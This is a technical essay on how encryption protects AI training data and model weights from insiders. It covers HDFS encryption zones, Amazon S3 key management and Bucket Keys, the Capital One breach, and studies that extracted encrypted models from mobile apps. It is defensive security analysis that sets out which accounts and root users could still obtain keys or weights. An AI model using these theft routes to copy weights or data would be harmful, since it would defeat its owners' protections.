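To encrypt files in HDFS, an administrator turns an empty directory into an encryption zone. The zone has one parent key, called the zone key, and every file in it has its own key. The name server stores each wrapped file key with the file's other metadata, while the zone key stays in a key store behind the key server.

According to Apache Hadoop's *Transparent Encryption in HDFS*, a program that opens a shard goes through these steps:

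1. The program asks the name server for the file. If the ordinary file permissions allow it, the name server returns the wrapped file key and says which version of the zone key wrapped it.
2. The program sends the wrapped key to the key server.
3. The key server checks whether this user may use the zone key. If so, it unwraps the file key and sends it back.
4. The program decrypts the file's blocks with the file key.

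The reader's machine decrypts the file, so the data servers handle only ciphertext and, unlike EFS, send only ciphertext over the network. However, the key server also has to send the file key to the reader, and it does not encrypt its connections by default. Cloudera (2020), which sells a data platform built on Hadoop, strongly recommends turning this encryption on.

In early tests, the Cloudera engineers who helped build the feature found that the extra steps slowed reads by about 7.5 per cent and writes hardly at all.

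### Two administrators

The storage administrator of an HDFS cluster has a superuser account. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Permissions Guide*, permission checks never fail for this account, and it can change the owner of any file. Without encryption, the superuser can therefore read every file.

In an encryption zone, the superuser can still copy every block and every wrapped key, but needs the key server to unwrap the keys. The superuser does not control the key server's permissions. HDFS also avoids fscrypt's problem with backups, because superusers can back up encrypted files and their wrapped keys through a special path without decrypting anything.

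The separation depends on the key server's settings. Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop Key Management Server (KMS)* describes two lists for each operation, a list of users who may perform it and a blacklist that overrides that list. Cloudera's set-up wizard blacklists HDFS superusers from unwrapping file keys. Cloudera also advises against letting superusers create, manage or read keys.

A separate key administrator manages the zone keys, and some routine jobs require both the key administrator and the superuser. For example, in Cloudera's instructions for replacing a zone key, the superuser identifies the zones that use it, the key administrator creates the new version, and the superuser updates the wrapped keys.

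Superusers can still decide who may open a file. Srinivas noted during development that an administrator could give a file to a new owner who was unable to decrypt it. If the new owner already had permission to use the zone key, however, that person could read the file.

### Inside a zone, only file permissions separate the files

The key server controls access to zone keys rather than to individual files, so a researcher who may use the zone key can have any wrapped file key in the zone unwrapped. Only the name server keeps this researcher out of a colleague's shards, by checking ordinary file permissions before it hands over a wrapped key. The superuser can change those permissions. A superuser working with one researcher who has permission for the zone key can therefore read the whole zone, although the superuser alone can read nothing in it.

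The developers at Cloudera say a rogue user can read only files that HDFS lets the user open and whose keys the key server will unwrap for that user. They attribute this limit partly to each file having its own key. In normal operation, though, the two sets of permissions would impose the same limit even if the whole zone used a single key.

File keys help in a narrower case, where a researcher who is allowed to read one shard also gets hold of a disk from a data server. If the zone had a single key, that key would decrypt every block on the disk. With file keys, the researcher would also need the other files' wrapped keys, which are on the name server. That protection has failed at least once. Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop CVE List* includes a flaw, since fixed, that let users see the metadata fields where HDFS keeps wrapped keys, even for files they could not read.

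The key server's log, like its permissions, does not distinguish between files in a zone. It groups requests by user, zone key and operation, and by default writes a total every ten seconds. After an incident, a laboratory could see that someone had unwrapped 600 file keys in a zone, but would need other records to find out which shards those keys belonged to.

A user who has permission to read the zone key itself can unwrap file keys without the server, so the log will not record that unwrapping.

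### The documented attackers

The Apache Hadoop documentation lists the attacks its developers considered. For most of them it states what else the attacker would need.

| Attacker | What they might obtain | Stated limit or mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with drives from the cluster | Encrypted blocks | Useless without the file keys |
| Thief with drives from the cluster | File keys that the operating system had moved from memory to disk | Useless without the encrypted blocks; disable or encrypt this use of the disk, or lock the keys in memory |
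| Someone with root access to cluster machines | Encrypted blocks, from disk or from a data server's memory | Useless without the file keys |
| Someone with root access to cluster machines | Wrapped keys from the name server's memory | Useless without the zone key and the encrypted blocks |
| Someone with root access to cluster machines | Recorded network traffic | Not enough without the zone key |
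| Someone with root access to cluster machines | File keys, access tokens and readable data from the memory of programs that use the files | "No mitigation" |
| HDFS administrator without root access | Encrypted blocks and wrapped keys | Useless without the zone keys |
| Rogue user | Keys to files they may read, saved for later | Replace zone keys periodically |

The entry marked "No mitigation" covers any program that reads encrypted files, including a training job. Jobs can use the tokens instead of a user's login to contact the key server, so the tokens may extend the attacker's access. By default, a token needs renewing every day and expires after seven days at most. The documentation's only advice on root access in general is to restrict and monitor it carefully.

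The entry for the HDFS administrator assumes that this person has no root access and can't log in to the account that runs HDFS. Many storage administrators will have root access because they maintain the machines. They still can't decrypt anything with what they find on a data server or the name server. But if they also administer the machines that run training jobs, they can copy keys and decrypted text from memory there.

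### What rolling a zone key changes

Rolling a zone key means replacing it with a new version. The key server keeps the old version to unwrap existing file keys and uses the new version to wrap the keys of new files.

New files do not start using the new key version immediately, because both the name server and the key server keep a stock of wrapped keys ready for them. With the default settings, up to 1,000 new files could get keys wrapped under the old version. In the worst case, a laboratory that rolled a key and then wrote a fresh copy of its 1,000 shards might have none that used the new version.

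To update existing files, the superuser starts a second operation, which Hadoop calls re-encryption. The name server sends the zone's wrapped keys to the key server in batches. The key server unwraps each one with the old version and wraps it again with the new one:

before: Wrap(zone key version 1, file key)

after: Wrap(zone key version 2, file key)

unchanged: Encrypt(file key, contents)

The operation re-encrypts the file keys but leaves the files unchanged. Cloudera's *Re-encrypting Encrypted Data Encryption Keys (EDEKs)* states that the same file key still decrypts each file afterwards. Because the files don't have to be rewritten, the operation is fast. Cloudera estimates two to six minutes for a million files, so 1,000 shards should take less than a second.

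Rolling and re-encryption help if someone has stolen a zone key, because the stolen key cannot decrypt wrapped keys copied after the update. It can still decrypt wrapped keys copied earlier and those in HDFS snapshots, which are read-only copies of a directory at a given moment. Re-encryption cannot alter snapshots, so Cloudera tells key administrators to delete them after a zone key has leaked.

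Rolling the zone key and re-encrypting the file keys does not affect a user who has saved unwrapped file keys, because neither those keys nor the file contents change. The Apache Hadoop documentation nevertheless gives rolling as the mitigation for rogue users. An earlier edition said only that such a user could collect keys and use them later. The current edition adds that the user already had access to the contents of those files, and that re-encryption is usually necessary after rolling.

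The user still needs the encrypted blocks, and HDFS will refuse new requests for them once an administrator removes the file permissions. Removing the permissions does not stop a program that already has the locations of a file's blocks from reading them.

In HDFS, a laboratory can make the saved keys useless for its current files by copying the shards into an encryption zone in the ordinary way and then deleting the originals. This works because ordinary copying gives every copy a new file key. Copies made through the superuser's backup path keep the old file keys, so the saved keys would still decrypt them.

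### One zone or ten

Suppose the laboratory puts its 1,000 shards either in one zone or in ten zones of 100, each with its own zone key and list of users. An engineer cleans 100 of the shards, which make up one zone in the second arrangement. The table shows how many shards each person or program can read in each arrangement, assuming the thief and the former engineer already have the encrypted files.

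| Person or program | One zone | Ten zones |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator whom the key server refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer, with file permissions set correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Engineer, if the file permissions let everyone read everything | 1,000 | 100 |
| Thief with one zone key and all the wrapped file keys | 1,000 | 100 |
| Training job that uses the whole dataset | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Former engineer who saved 100 file keys, after the laboratory rolls the zone keys | 100 | 100 |

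Ten zones make a difference only when file permissions or the protection of a zone key fails. Both failures are plausible enough to make the extra zones worthwhile, but the laboratory has to write a separate list of users for each zone key. Otherwise, the key server applies a default list to every key, and the engineer could again read 1,000 shards when file permissions fail. The server also has to apply the lists correctly. The Apache Hadoop list of flaws includes a faulty update that made some key servers grant access to the wrong users.

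More zones also make the data harder to work with. HDFS prevents anyone from moving a file between zones so that administrators can find every file under a compromised zone key. An engineer would have to copy a cleaned shard into another zone instead. Cloudera recommends a single zone for all the files of HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, because HBase may need to move files between its directories.

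Service accounts, which programs use to do work for many people, can undo the separation between zones. *CVE-2017-3166* (Ajisaka, 2017) announced a flaw in YARN, Hadoop's job scheduler, that affected clusters where YARN's account could use every zone key. If an encrypted file's ordinary permissions let everyone read it, only the zone key protected its contents from outsiders. When a job needed such a file, YARN could decrypt it and leave the copy where other users' jobs could read it. Apache fixed the flaw in versions 2.7.4 and 3.0.0-alpha4.

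A laboratory that gave each model its own zone would face a similar problem with evaluation, the routine testing of checkpoints during and after training. Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 times in six months that jobs at ByteDance had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of processors, and 19,844 of these were for evaluation. If one service account ran all such tests, it would need permission to use every model's zone key, and an insider who controlled it could decrypt every checkpoint.

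## Amazon S3 and the Capital One breach: one account that may unlock every object

In Hadoop, anyone allowed to use a zone's key can have any file key in that zone unwrapped and sent to their machine. Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, can be stricter. Its key server can check and record requests for each file separately, and readers never receive the file keys. But a training job on S3 normally runs under one account that can read the whole dataset, even when each file is encrypted separately.

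S3 stores files as "objects" in containers called buckets. Laboratories can use it for both datasets and checkpoints. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch now supports Distributed Checkpoint* (2024) announced a faster way to save checkpoints to S3 from PyTorch, an open-source framework for training models. AWS mentions foundation models with checkpoints of hundreds of gigabytes.

### One key request per object

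S3 has automatically encrypted every new object since January 2023. By default it manages the keys itself and decrypts an object for anyone whom its own permissions allow to read it. Customers who want a second check can choose SSE-KMS, which stands for server-side encryption with keys from KMS, AWS's key server. AWS documents the following steps for an upload:

1. S3 requests a file key from the key server.
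2. The key server generates one, wraps it under a parent key, and returns both the file key and the wrapped copy.
3. S3 encrypts the object and removes the file key from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the wrapped key with the object.

When a reader downloads an object, S3 has the key server unwrap the file key. S3 then decrypts the object, removes the key from memory, and sends the contents to the reader over an encrypted connection.

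The reader therefore needs permission from S3 to read the object and permission from the key server to decrypt with the parent key. A storage administrator with only the first permission cannot read the contents. A laboratory has to create its own parent key to control who gets the second permission, because customers can't change the permissions on keys that AWS creates automatically.

With S3, unlike Hadoop, an engineer who leaves the laboratory has no file keys to take, because S3 does the decrypting. The engineer could still have saved readable copies of the shards, and the laboratory has to trust Amazon's servers, which handle the unencrypted contents.

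SSE-KMS can also distinguish between objects under the same parent key. With each request, S3 sends the key server the object's full name, and decryption fails if the name differs from the one used at encryption. A laboratory can include this name in its rules for the parent key, so it could encrypt all 1,000 shards under one parent key and still have the key server unwrap only 100 of the file keys for a particular engineer. The name also appears in the log of key requests, so after an incident the laboratory could list the shards someone had opened.

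S3 lets programs upload a large object, such as a checkpoint, in several parts. Under SSE-KMS, an account that uploads this way needs permission to decrypt as well as encrypt, even if it only saves checkpoints. S3 permissions can still stop the account from reading them, but the key server no longer provides a second barrier.

### What Bucket Keys take away

Amazon charges for key-server requests, and SSE-KMS normally makes one every time somebody reads or writes an object. In 2020, AWS introduced S3 Bucket Keys to reduce the number of these requests. With this option, the key server gives S3 a bucket-level key. S3 keeps it for a limited time and uses it as a parent key to create a different file key for each object.

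AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* states that Bucket Keys can cut KMS request costs by up to 99 per cent and lists what else changes when they are used.

| | SSE-KMS without Bucket Keys | SSE-KMS with Bucket Keys |
|---|---|---|
| File keys | One per object | One per object |
| Check against the key's policy | At every read or write | Only when S3 contacts the key server |
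| Narrowest unit that a key policy can name | One object | One bucket |
| Name in the key server's log | The object | The bucket |

Every object still has its own key, so a laboratory that turned on Bucket Keys could truthfully say that it used per-file encryption. But it could no longer control or record the use of those keys file by file.

AWS states that requests that use an existing bucket-level key do not go to the key server and, by design, are not checked against the key policy. If a laboratory discovers that an insider is misusing a role and removes the role's permission to use the parent key, S3 may therefore keep decrypting objects with a bucket-level key it already has. AWS says only that this key has a limited lifetime. To shut the insider out quickly, the laboratory would also need to remove the role's permission to read the objects in S3.

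S3 now sends the key server the bucket's name instead of the object's, so policies that name single objects stop working. The rule that let an engineer open 100 named shards would no longer match any request. AWS tells customers to rewrite such rules to name the bucket, but the new rule would cover all 1,000 shards. S3's own permissions could still limit the engineer to those 100, much as ordinary file permissions do inside a Hadoop zone.

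The key server's log also becomes less informative. S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester so that the log shows who had access, but one "requester" may be many people or programs. On AWS, they commonly work under a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session. The Bucket Keys feature originally gave each session its own bucket-level key. According to AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, sessions with the same role and the same restrictions now share one, which raised the saving from 55 per cent to as much as 99 per cent in some workloads. An insider who starts a new session under the training job's role may therefore leave no entry of their own in the key server's log. The laboratory would have to rely on the separate log of object access that S3 can keep.

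Bucket Keys still keep objects under different parent keys separate, because S3 shares a bucket-level key only among objects under the same parent key. AWS describes shared buckets in which each team or customer encrypts its objects under its own parent key and can revoke other people's access to that key. Ten parent keys would therefore still divide the laboratory's shards into ten groups.

### When the saving matters

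AWS charges $0.03 for 10,000 key requests, after 20,000 free requests a month, and $1 a month for each parent key that a customer creates. If R is the number of requests in a month, the charge for them is:

cost = (R − 20,000) ÷ 10,000 × $0.03

AWS also limits the rate of requests. Its *Request quotas* gives default limits of 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 requests a second, depending on the region. Each limit covers all the requests a customer account makes in that region for keys of the kind S3 uses. AWS doubled these limits in July 2024.

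Reading the 1,000 shards once takes 1,000 requests if the job downloads each shard in one piece. That is within the free allowance, and would cost 0.3 cents without it. Reading a billion small objects once takes a billion requests, which cost about $3,000. The table also includes a billion samples packed into shards. The packing ratio, 4,093 samples in a shard of about 67 megabytes, comes from an example in MosaicML's *Main Concepts*, the documentation for Streaming, an open-source data loader (software that fetches training data for a job).

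| Dataset, read once | Key requests | Cost after the free allowance | Time at 10,000 a second | Time at 100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shards | 1,000 | $0 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A billion samples, packed into shards | 244,320 | $0.67 | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| A billion objects, with Bucket Keys saving 99 per cent | 10 million | $30 | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| A billion objects, without Bucket Keys | 1 billion | $3,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |

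These figures are minimums for a full read. A job makes more requests if several machines download the same object, a program reads an object in pieces, or the job reads the data more than once. Uploading a dataset also takes one request per object.

For a laboratory that can afford to train large models, $3,000 is trivial, but the cost begins to matter at many billions of reads. A hundred passes over the billion objects would cost about $300,000, and Bucket Keys could save $297,000 of it. Request limits may become a problem sooner, once the laboratory's machines together open more than 10,000 objects a second, or 100,000 in the regions with the highest limit. AWS will consider raising these limits on request, but it lists a fixed limit of 1,800 requests a second for customers who keep their parent keys in their own hardware or outside AWS. At that rate, a billion requests would take more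 than six days, although 1,000 would take less than a second.

Few laboratories would want to train on a billion separate objects. Packing the samples into shards reduces the number of requests about 4,000-fold, while Bucket Keys reduce it at most 100-fold. With packing, one key covers thousands of samples, but the key server still checks and records every shard. A laboratory with 1,000 shards, or even 244,320, would save less than a dollar by using Bucket Keys and would lose those checks. AWS recommends Bucket Keys as a best practice for customers who must meet encryption rules, so a laboratory may give up the checks by following general advice.

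### The account that reads everything

None of these checks narrows the access of an account that has permission for every shard, and a training job's account usually does.

In SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, for example, whoever starts a training job names an execution role for it. The service uses that role to read the job's data from S3, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*. If the data are encrypted with SSE-KMS, the role also needs permission to decrypt with the parent key.

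A customer can restrict the role to particular buckets. AWS also offers a much broader, ready-made set of permissions for training jobs, introduced in June 2026. It lets a job read any bucket in the customer's AWS account and decrypt with any key the customer manages there, as long as the decryption requests come through S3. An insider who controls such a job can read its dataset, every checkpoint, and the data of any other project in the account, unless the policies of individual keys or buckets block access.

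Narrower permissions would keep the insider out of other projects, but the insider could still reach the job's entire dataset, because the job has to read all of it.

According to Streaming's documentation, the loader starts a run by downloading an index of the shards and dividing the samples among the machines, then among their processors and the worker programs that fetch data. Shortly before training needs a sample, a worker checks whether the shard containing it is already on the machine's disk and, if not, downloads the shard from cloud storage. Each worker handles only part of the data, but together they go through everything the job has selected.

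The selection often combines several sources. In one of MosaicML's examples, a quarter of the training data comes from one set of shards and three quarters from another. If a laboratory encrypted the two sets under different parent keys, the training job would need permission to use both keys.

Disk space is limited, so the loader can delete shards it has already used. MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval* explains that if the limit on local storage is too low, the loader may repeatedly delete shards and download them again. With SSE-KMS, each new download leads to another key request unless a bucket-level key makes that unnecessary. The key server approves the request as it did the first, because the role keeps its permission after the job has finished with a file.

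S3 comes closer than Linux or Hadoop to keeping a file key in memory only while it is needed. It removes the key after every download, and the training machine never has it. This gives little protection against someone who controls the machine. Suppose an insider gains root access while the job has 8 shards on its local disk. Copying the machine's memory yields no file keys, whereas it yielded 8 in the earlier example, where the machine decrypted the shards itself. But the insider can read the 8 shards from the disk and use the job's role to request the other 992, as well as the checkpoint files if the job may load them.

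A job's processes also divide up its checkpoints. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) describes a format in which each process in a training job saves its own part of the model in at least one file, so a job with 64 processes could produce the 64 files of the worked example. When the job resumes, each process reads only the parts it needs, but together the processes need the whole checkpoint. A single process can also load the entire model if it fits on one machine.

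No single machine has to read everything, so giving each machine a separate role would reduce what an insider could open. If ten machines share the 1,000 shards equally and the job goes through the data once, each machine needs about 100, and an insider with root access to one machine could open only those. However, a SageMaker job uses one role for its data, and the division of work can change. MosaicML advertises that engineers can take a checkpoint from a run on 64 processors and continue on 8 with the samples in the same order, in which case each processor has to handle far more of the data. PyTorch's format also allows a job to load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of machines, which changes the parts that each process reads. The laboratory would have to reassign permissions each time the arrangement changed, and an insider who controlled the program that assigned them could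 obtain everything.

The key server's log is of limited help in catching such an insider, because a complete pass through the dataset under the job's role produces the same kinds of entries whether the job or a thief makes it. An unusual time or an extra pass might reveal the thief if somebody was watching for it. The laboratory could ask AWS for a lower request limit to slow a thief down, but the same limit would apply to its own jobs. The limit would have to be thousands of times lower than the default to noticeably slow the theft of 1,000 shards.

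### The Capital One breach

In March 2019, an outsider exploited a configuration error at Capital One, a large US bank, and copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bank stored the data on servers rented from AWS.

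Capital One had encrypted the data, but it acknowledged in its public statement that, because of the particular circumstances, the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data" (Capital One, 2019). The statement does not name the encryption service or describe how the bank arranged its keys, so the case is not evidence about SSE-KMS or Bucket Keys specifically. The case still shows that an intruder can get readable data out of encrypted storage on a very large scale without breaking the encryption.

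CERT-EU's *Massive breach at Capital One, purportedly due to a cloud misconfiguration* (2019), a memo from the computer security team of the EU institutions, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that AWS "functioned as designed". That is consistent with what the bank reported, because server-side encryption is designed to decrypt data for any account with permission, no matter who is using it. Dividing the same data among more file keys would not have helped if the intruder's access was enough to have each key unwrapped.

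The bank dates the intrusion to 22 and 23 March, and an outside security researcher reported the vulnerability to it on 17 July, nearly four months later. If the bank kept records of decryption, they did not lead to an earlier discovery. According to CERT-EU, the FBI suspected the intruder of downloading nearly 30 gigabytes, or about 450 shards of the size in MosaicML's example. A laboratory that moves many terabytes a day could easily overlook a transfer of that size.

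Capital One also protects some of its most sensitive data by tokenising selected fields, most notably Social Security numbers and account numbers. Tokenisation replaces the real value with a cryptographically generated substitute. In its full statement, the bank said that the method and keys for recovering the real values were different from those used to encrypt the data, and that the tokenised data remained protected. Someone who decrypted a file would have found only the substitute in any field the bank had tokenised.

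Despite tokenisation, the intruder obtained about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers of US customers, as well as about 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In 2021, Capital One found roughly 4,700 more people in the United States whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. If the bank is right that no tokenised data were exposed, these numbers must have been in data that it had not tokenised, although its statement does not explain why. The Social Security numbers in the first announcement amount to about 0.14 per cent of the people affected in the United States, while the Canadian numbers amount to about 17 per cent of those affected there.

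The tokenised fields stayed protected because the access that unlocked the rest of the data did not include their separate keys. A bank can set this up because many of its programs don't need real Social Security numbers.

A laboratory could tokenise details that a model doesn't need to learn, such as identification numbers in a collection of documents. The training job would read the substitutes, so its role wouldn't need permission to recover the originals. But the job would still need the rest of the text in readable form. Tokenising a checkpoint would achieve even less, because a program needs the real weights to run the model.

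## Encrypted models in mobile apps: what a file key protects once the model runs

Mobile app developers encrypt models to protect them from the apps' users, and researchers have measured how well this works once the phone decrypts and runs the model.

Many apps recognise faces, read bank cards or edit photos with a model stored on the phone. The feature works without a network connection, and the user's photos don't have to leave the phone. But every user gets a copy of the model. These models are often small enough to fit in one file, so a single file key can encrypt the whole model, whereas the checkpoint in the worked example needs 64 keys.

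### How an iPhone gets the key to a model

Core ML is Apple's framework for running models inside apps. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for developers, explains how it handles encrypted models:

1. A developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming software. Apple's server generates the key, stores it and sends back a copy, which Xcode saves as a file.
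2. The developer shares the key file with the rest of the team.
3. Xcode encrypts the model with this key when it builds the app.
4. The first time the app loads the model on a phone, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's server and stores it on the phone.
5. The system decrypts the model into memory. The copy in the phone's storage stays encrypted.

After the first load, the phone uses its stored key, so Apple's server handles one request per phone. S3 without Bucket Keys, by contrast, contacts the key server at every read.

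Xcode encrypts the model before the app reaches any user, so the same file key has to work on every phone. The encryption can keep out someone who has only the app's files, but it treats all users the same. It also does little to restrict the developer's own staff, because they share the key file and Xcode encrypts only the compiled copy that goes into the app, leaving their original model file readable.

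Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* still explains how to encrypt a model. However, in the forum thread *Core ML RIP?*, an Apple engineer recommends a newer framework, Core AI, for generative models. The overview in Apple's *Core AI* lists no encryption feature, so developers who want to encrypt such models may have to write their own code.

Keeping a decrypted model only in memory can cause problems that have little to do with the key. In a forum post, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a developer who had encrypted a Core ML model independently of Apple's system reported that it ran much more slowly when the app loaded it entirely from memory. It ran fast if the app first wrote a decrypted copy to disk, which the developer wanted to avoid.

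### How many apps encrypted their models

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, made the first large measurement of how well apps protect their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps, taking new and trending ones from Google Play and recently updated ones from two Chinese stores. Of these apps, 1,468 stored models on the phone, and 602 of those, or 41 per cent, did not encrypt them. Anyone could get the models in those 602 apps by downloading and unpacking the apps.

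| Store | Apps collected | Apps with models on the phone | Share of those that encrypted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

The overall figure mostly reflects one Chinese store, which supplied 77 per cent of the apps with models. On Google Play, about three-quarters of such apps left their models unprotected. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on model theft, cites a 2019 survey of 16,500 Google Play apps in which only 19.2 per cent of the 211 extracted models were encrypted.

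Sun and colleagues identified encryption by checking whether a file's bytes looked almost perfectly random, after ruling out compressed files, which can look similar. They did not count obfuscation, which disguises a model's structure, because a thief can still run an obfuscated model. In a test on 219 apps known to use machine learning, their software missed 30, all built with less common frameworks.

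### What the researchers recovered

That left 866 apps with encrypted models. The researchers tried to recover models from 82 of them, acting as a phone's owner with ordinary tools and no special skill. They picked 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play. The other 59 came from the Chinese stores, where the researchers favoured widely used models.

The model ran in only 29 of the 82 apps. Some of the others would not install, and many of the Chinese ones required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers recovered a readable model from 18 of the 29, which is 62 per cent, although they report it as 66 per cent.

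Neither percentage is a good estimate for encrypted apps in general. The researchers allowed two hours per app and prioritized apps whose models they expected to extract easily, which probably raised the success rate. But they deliberately kept their tools simple and attribute the 11 failures to the limits of those tools. They regard their results as a lower bound on the problem.

The 18 recovered models were used in 347 apps, about 40 per cent of those with encrypted models. Developers often buy models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, so the same encrypted file appears in many apps. One model was in 81 apps. An attacker can take a supplier's model from whichever app protects it least, even if the other apps protect it well.

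One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. The researchers still recovered the models, because the app had to remove every layer before it could use them.

The general reason such thefts work, according to Nayan and colleagues, is that an app needs a readable copy of the model in memory to run it, however many times the developer has encrypted it. Most of the apps in the 2020 study also failed to erase that copy after using it, much as Linux can leave traces of a file in memory after removing its key.

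Homomorphic encryption is the one exception in principle. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the weights could stay encrypted while the model runs. Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real applications.

They do credit ordinary encryption with preventing large-scale theft. A program can unpack thousands of apps and collect every unencrypted model automatically, but to recover an encrypted model, someone has to get that app working. Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 apps for models but tried to recover encrypted ones from only 82.

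### What a stolen model is worth

Sun and colleagues did not observe any actual losses. They estimated what a thief would save, either on a licence or on developing a similar model. Face++, a supplier of face recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app use its models offline on any number of phones. For development, they added up the following costs for a team working for a year:

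| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labelling 750,000 images | $9,000 |
| Five engineers at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
| Storage and computing | $38,040 |
| Total | $772,040 |

They also suggest that losses could reach millions of dollars, depending on a company's revenue and what its models cost, but they call their financial analysis subjective. It is of little use for estimating the value of a large laboratory's models, because salaries make up 94 per cent of the total cost and the computing budget is for a small image model.

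Some people already appeared to be using models without paying. In 60 cases, apps from different companies shared a licence, and one licence appeared in apps from 12 companies. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate.

The researchers contacted 12 major companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware.

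### Later studies

A thief may not need to decrypt a model, because the app's own code can do it. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) took 1,511 of the most installed Android apps with models on the phone and tried to run the models through the apps' code. They succeeded with 1,250 apps (83 per cent). This figure is not comparable with the 62 per cent in the earlier study, because it includes apps with unencrypted models and counts an app as a success if the researchers could use its model, even without extracting the weights.

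The same distinction matters on iPhones, which Ren and colleagues did not test. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes a security consultant's attempt to decrypt a Core ML model. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key. Pastuszak could not get the key off the phone, but could still feed chosen inputs to the encrypted model through the running app and get its predictions.

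Apple's system held up better in this attempt than the Android apps did in 2020, because the attacker did not extract the weights. But this was one person's attempt, and a more determined attacker might get further.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, calling the theft of models from users' devices "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protections such as hardware enclaves, which shield a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. "Theoretically" is too strong, because homomorphic encryption can in principle keep a model encrypted while it runs, but it is still too slow to give app developers a practical alternative.

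Attempts to steal a model can still fail, even if the problem is "unsolvable". In a small pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that the method from 2020 failed on nearly half of the encrypted models they tried. Some of the recovered models lacked information needed to use them, such as a description of their inputs. In other cases, the app decrypted its model in a way the method did not recognise. These obstacles slow a thief down, but a developer cannot count on them to stop one who is skilled and patient.

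Huang and colleagues respond by making stolen models easier to identify. Their software adds a watermark, a hidden response to certain inputs that the owner can test for in a suspected copy. The software worked on 327 of 403 Android apps, or 81 per cent. A watermark may help an owner prove a theft, but it doesn't prevent one.

Much of the research has focused on preventing such thefts. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works from 2019 to 2025 on attacking and defending models on users' devices. About half of the defences were meant to protect intellectual property, while a quarter of the attacks targeted it. The review also notes that many studies have found ways around the isolation these devices provide, including enclaves.

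### A phone's owner and a laboratory's employee

A phone's owner has the encrypted model, an app that is allowed to decrypt it, and control of the device the app runs on. The owner can also work unobserved and without a time limit. Lab employees seldom have all of these advantages, so the findings from phones apply to some employees much more than to others.

| Person in the laboratory | Closest equivalent on a phone | Does encrypting the model files keep the weights from them? |
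|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator without the file keys | Someone who has the app's files but cannot run the app | Yes |
| Someone with root access to the machines that run the model | The phone's owner | No |
| Researcher whose account may load the checkpoint | A member of the app developer's team | No |
| Researcher who may only send inputs to the model | Someone using an app whose model runs on a server | Encryption makes no difference, because the weights stay on machines they do not control |

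The findings apply fully to insiders with root access, who can read the weights from the memory of the program that runs the model. Separate keys for the 64 checkpoint files would hinder these insiders no more than the loan app's extra layer of encryption did the researchers.

The size of its models gives the laboratory some protection that app developers lack. The largest model in the 2020 study's list of recovered models was 20 megabytes, which takes moments to copy. A 200-gigabyte checkpoint is 10,000 times larger, so copying it takes longer and is easier to notice. The checkpoint may also be spread over several machines, so that root access to one gives the insider only part of the model. But the same administrators may well manage all the machines.

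Encrypted models are hard to steal in bulk because a thief who wants thousands of models has to get thousands of apps working. This is less reassuring for a laboratory than for the app industry, since a thief inside a laboratory may want only its best model and can spend weeks on it.

A researcher who is allowed to load the checkpoint gets the weights without having to search a machine's memory. If the researcher can also save them to a workstation, the laboratory loses any control it had over the machine that holds them, and the researcher is in much the same position as a phone's owner.

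An app developer who puts a model on the phone has to let every user's phone decrypt it, while a laboratory can decide which machines receive the file keys and who has root access to them. The laboratory can run the model on those machines and let most researchers use it over the network. App developers can do something similar by keeping a model on a server. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote models, nearly as many as had models on the phone.

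Researchers who can only send inputs to a model may still be able to imitate it. Nayan and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers trained a substitute on a model's answers, and some of the substitutes were highly accurate. Most of these experiments used image models and standard test datasets, so they don't show how well an insider could imitate a laboratory's largest models. File keys don't prevent this kind of copying, because the attacker doesn't need the model's files. The laboratory would have to limit or monitor each researcher's queries.

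## Training inside hardware enclaves: keys released to approved code instead of people

In the systems described so far, someone with root access to a machine can read any file the machine decrypts. Hardware enclaves can prevent this. An enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The hardware shields the enclave's memory from the rest of the computer, including its operating system, and from administrators. An administrator can still stop a training job running in an enclave, but cannot read the shards it has decrypted unless the hardware protection fails.

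Enclaves also let a laboratory give keys to a program instead of a person or an account. This depends on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code an enclave is running. A key server that checks attestation would refuse to give keys to an insider who had taken over the training job's account, unless they were running the approved program in a real enclave.

### How an enclave gets the keys

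Designs differ in detail, but training on data from several owners generally works like this:

1. Each owner encrypts a dataset under their own key and uploads the ciphertext to ordinary storage.
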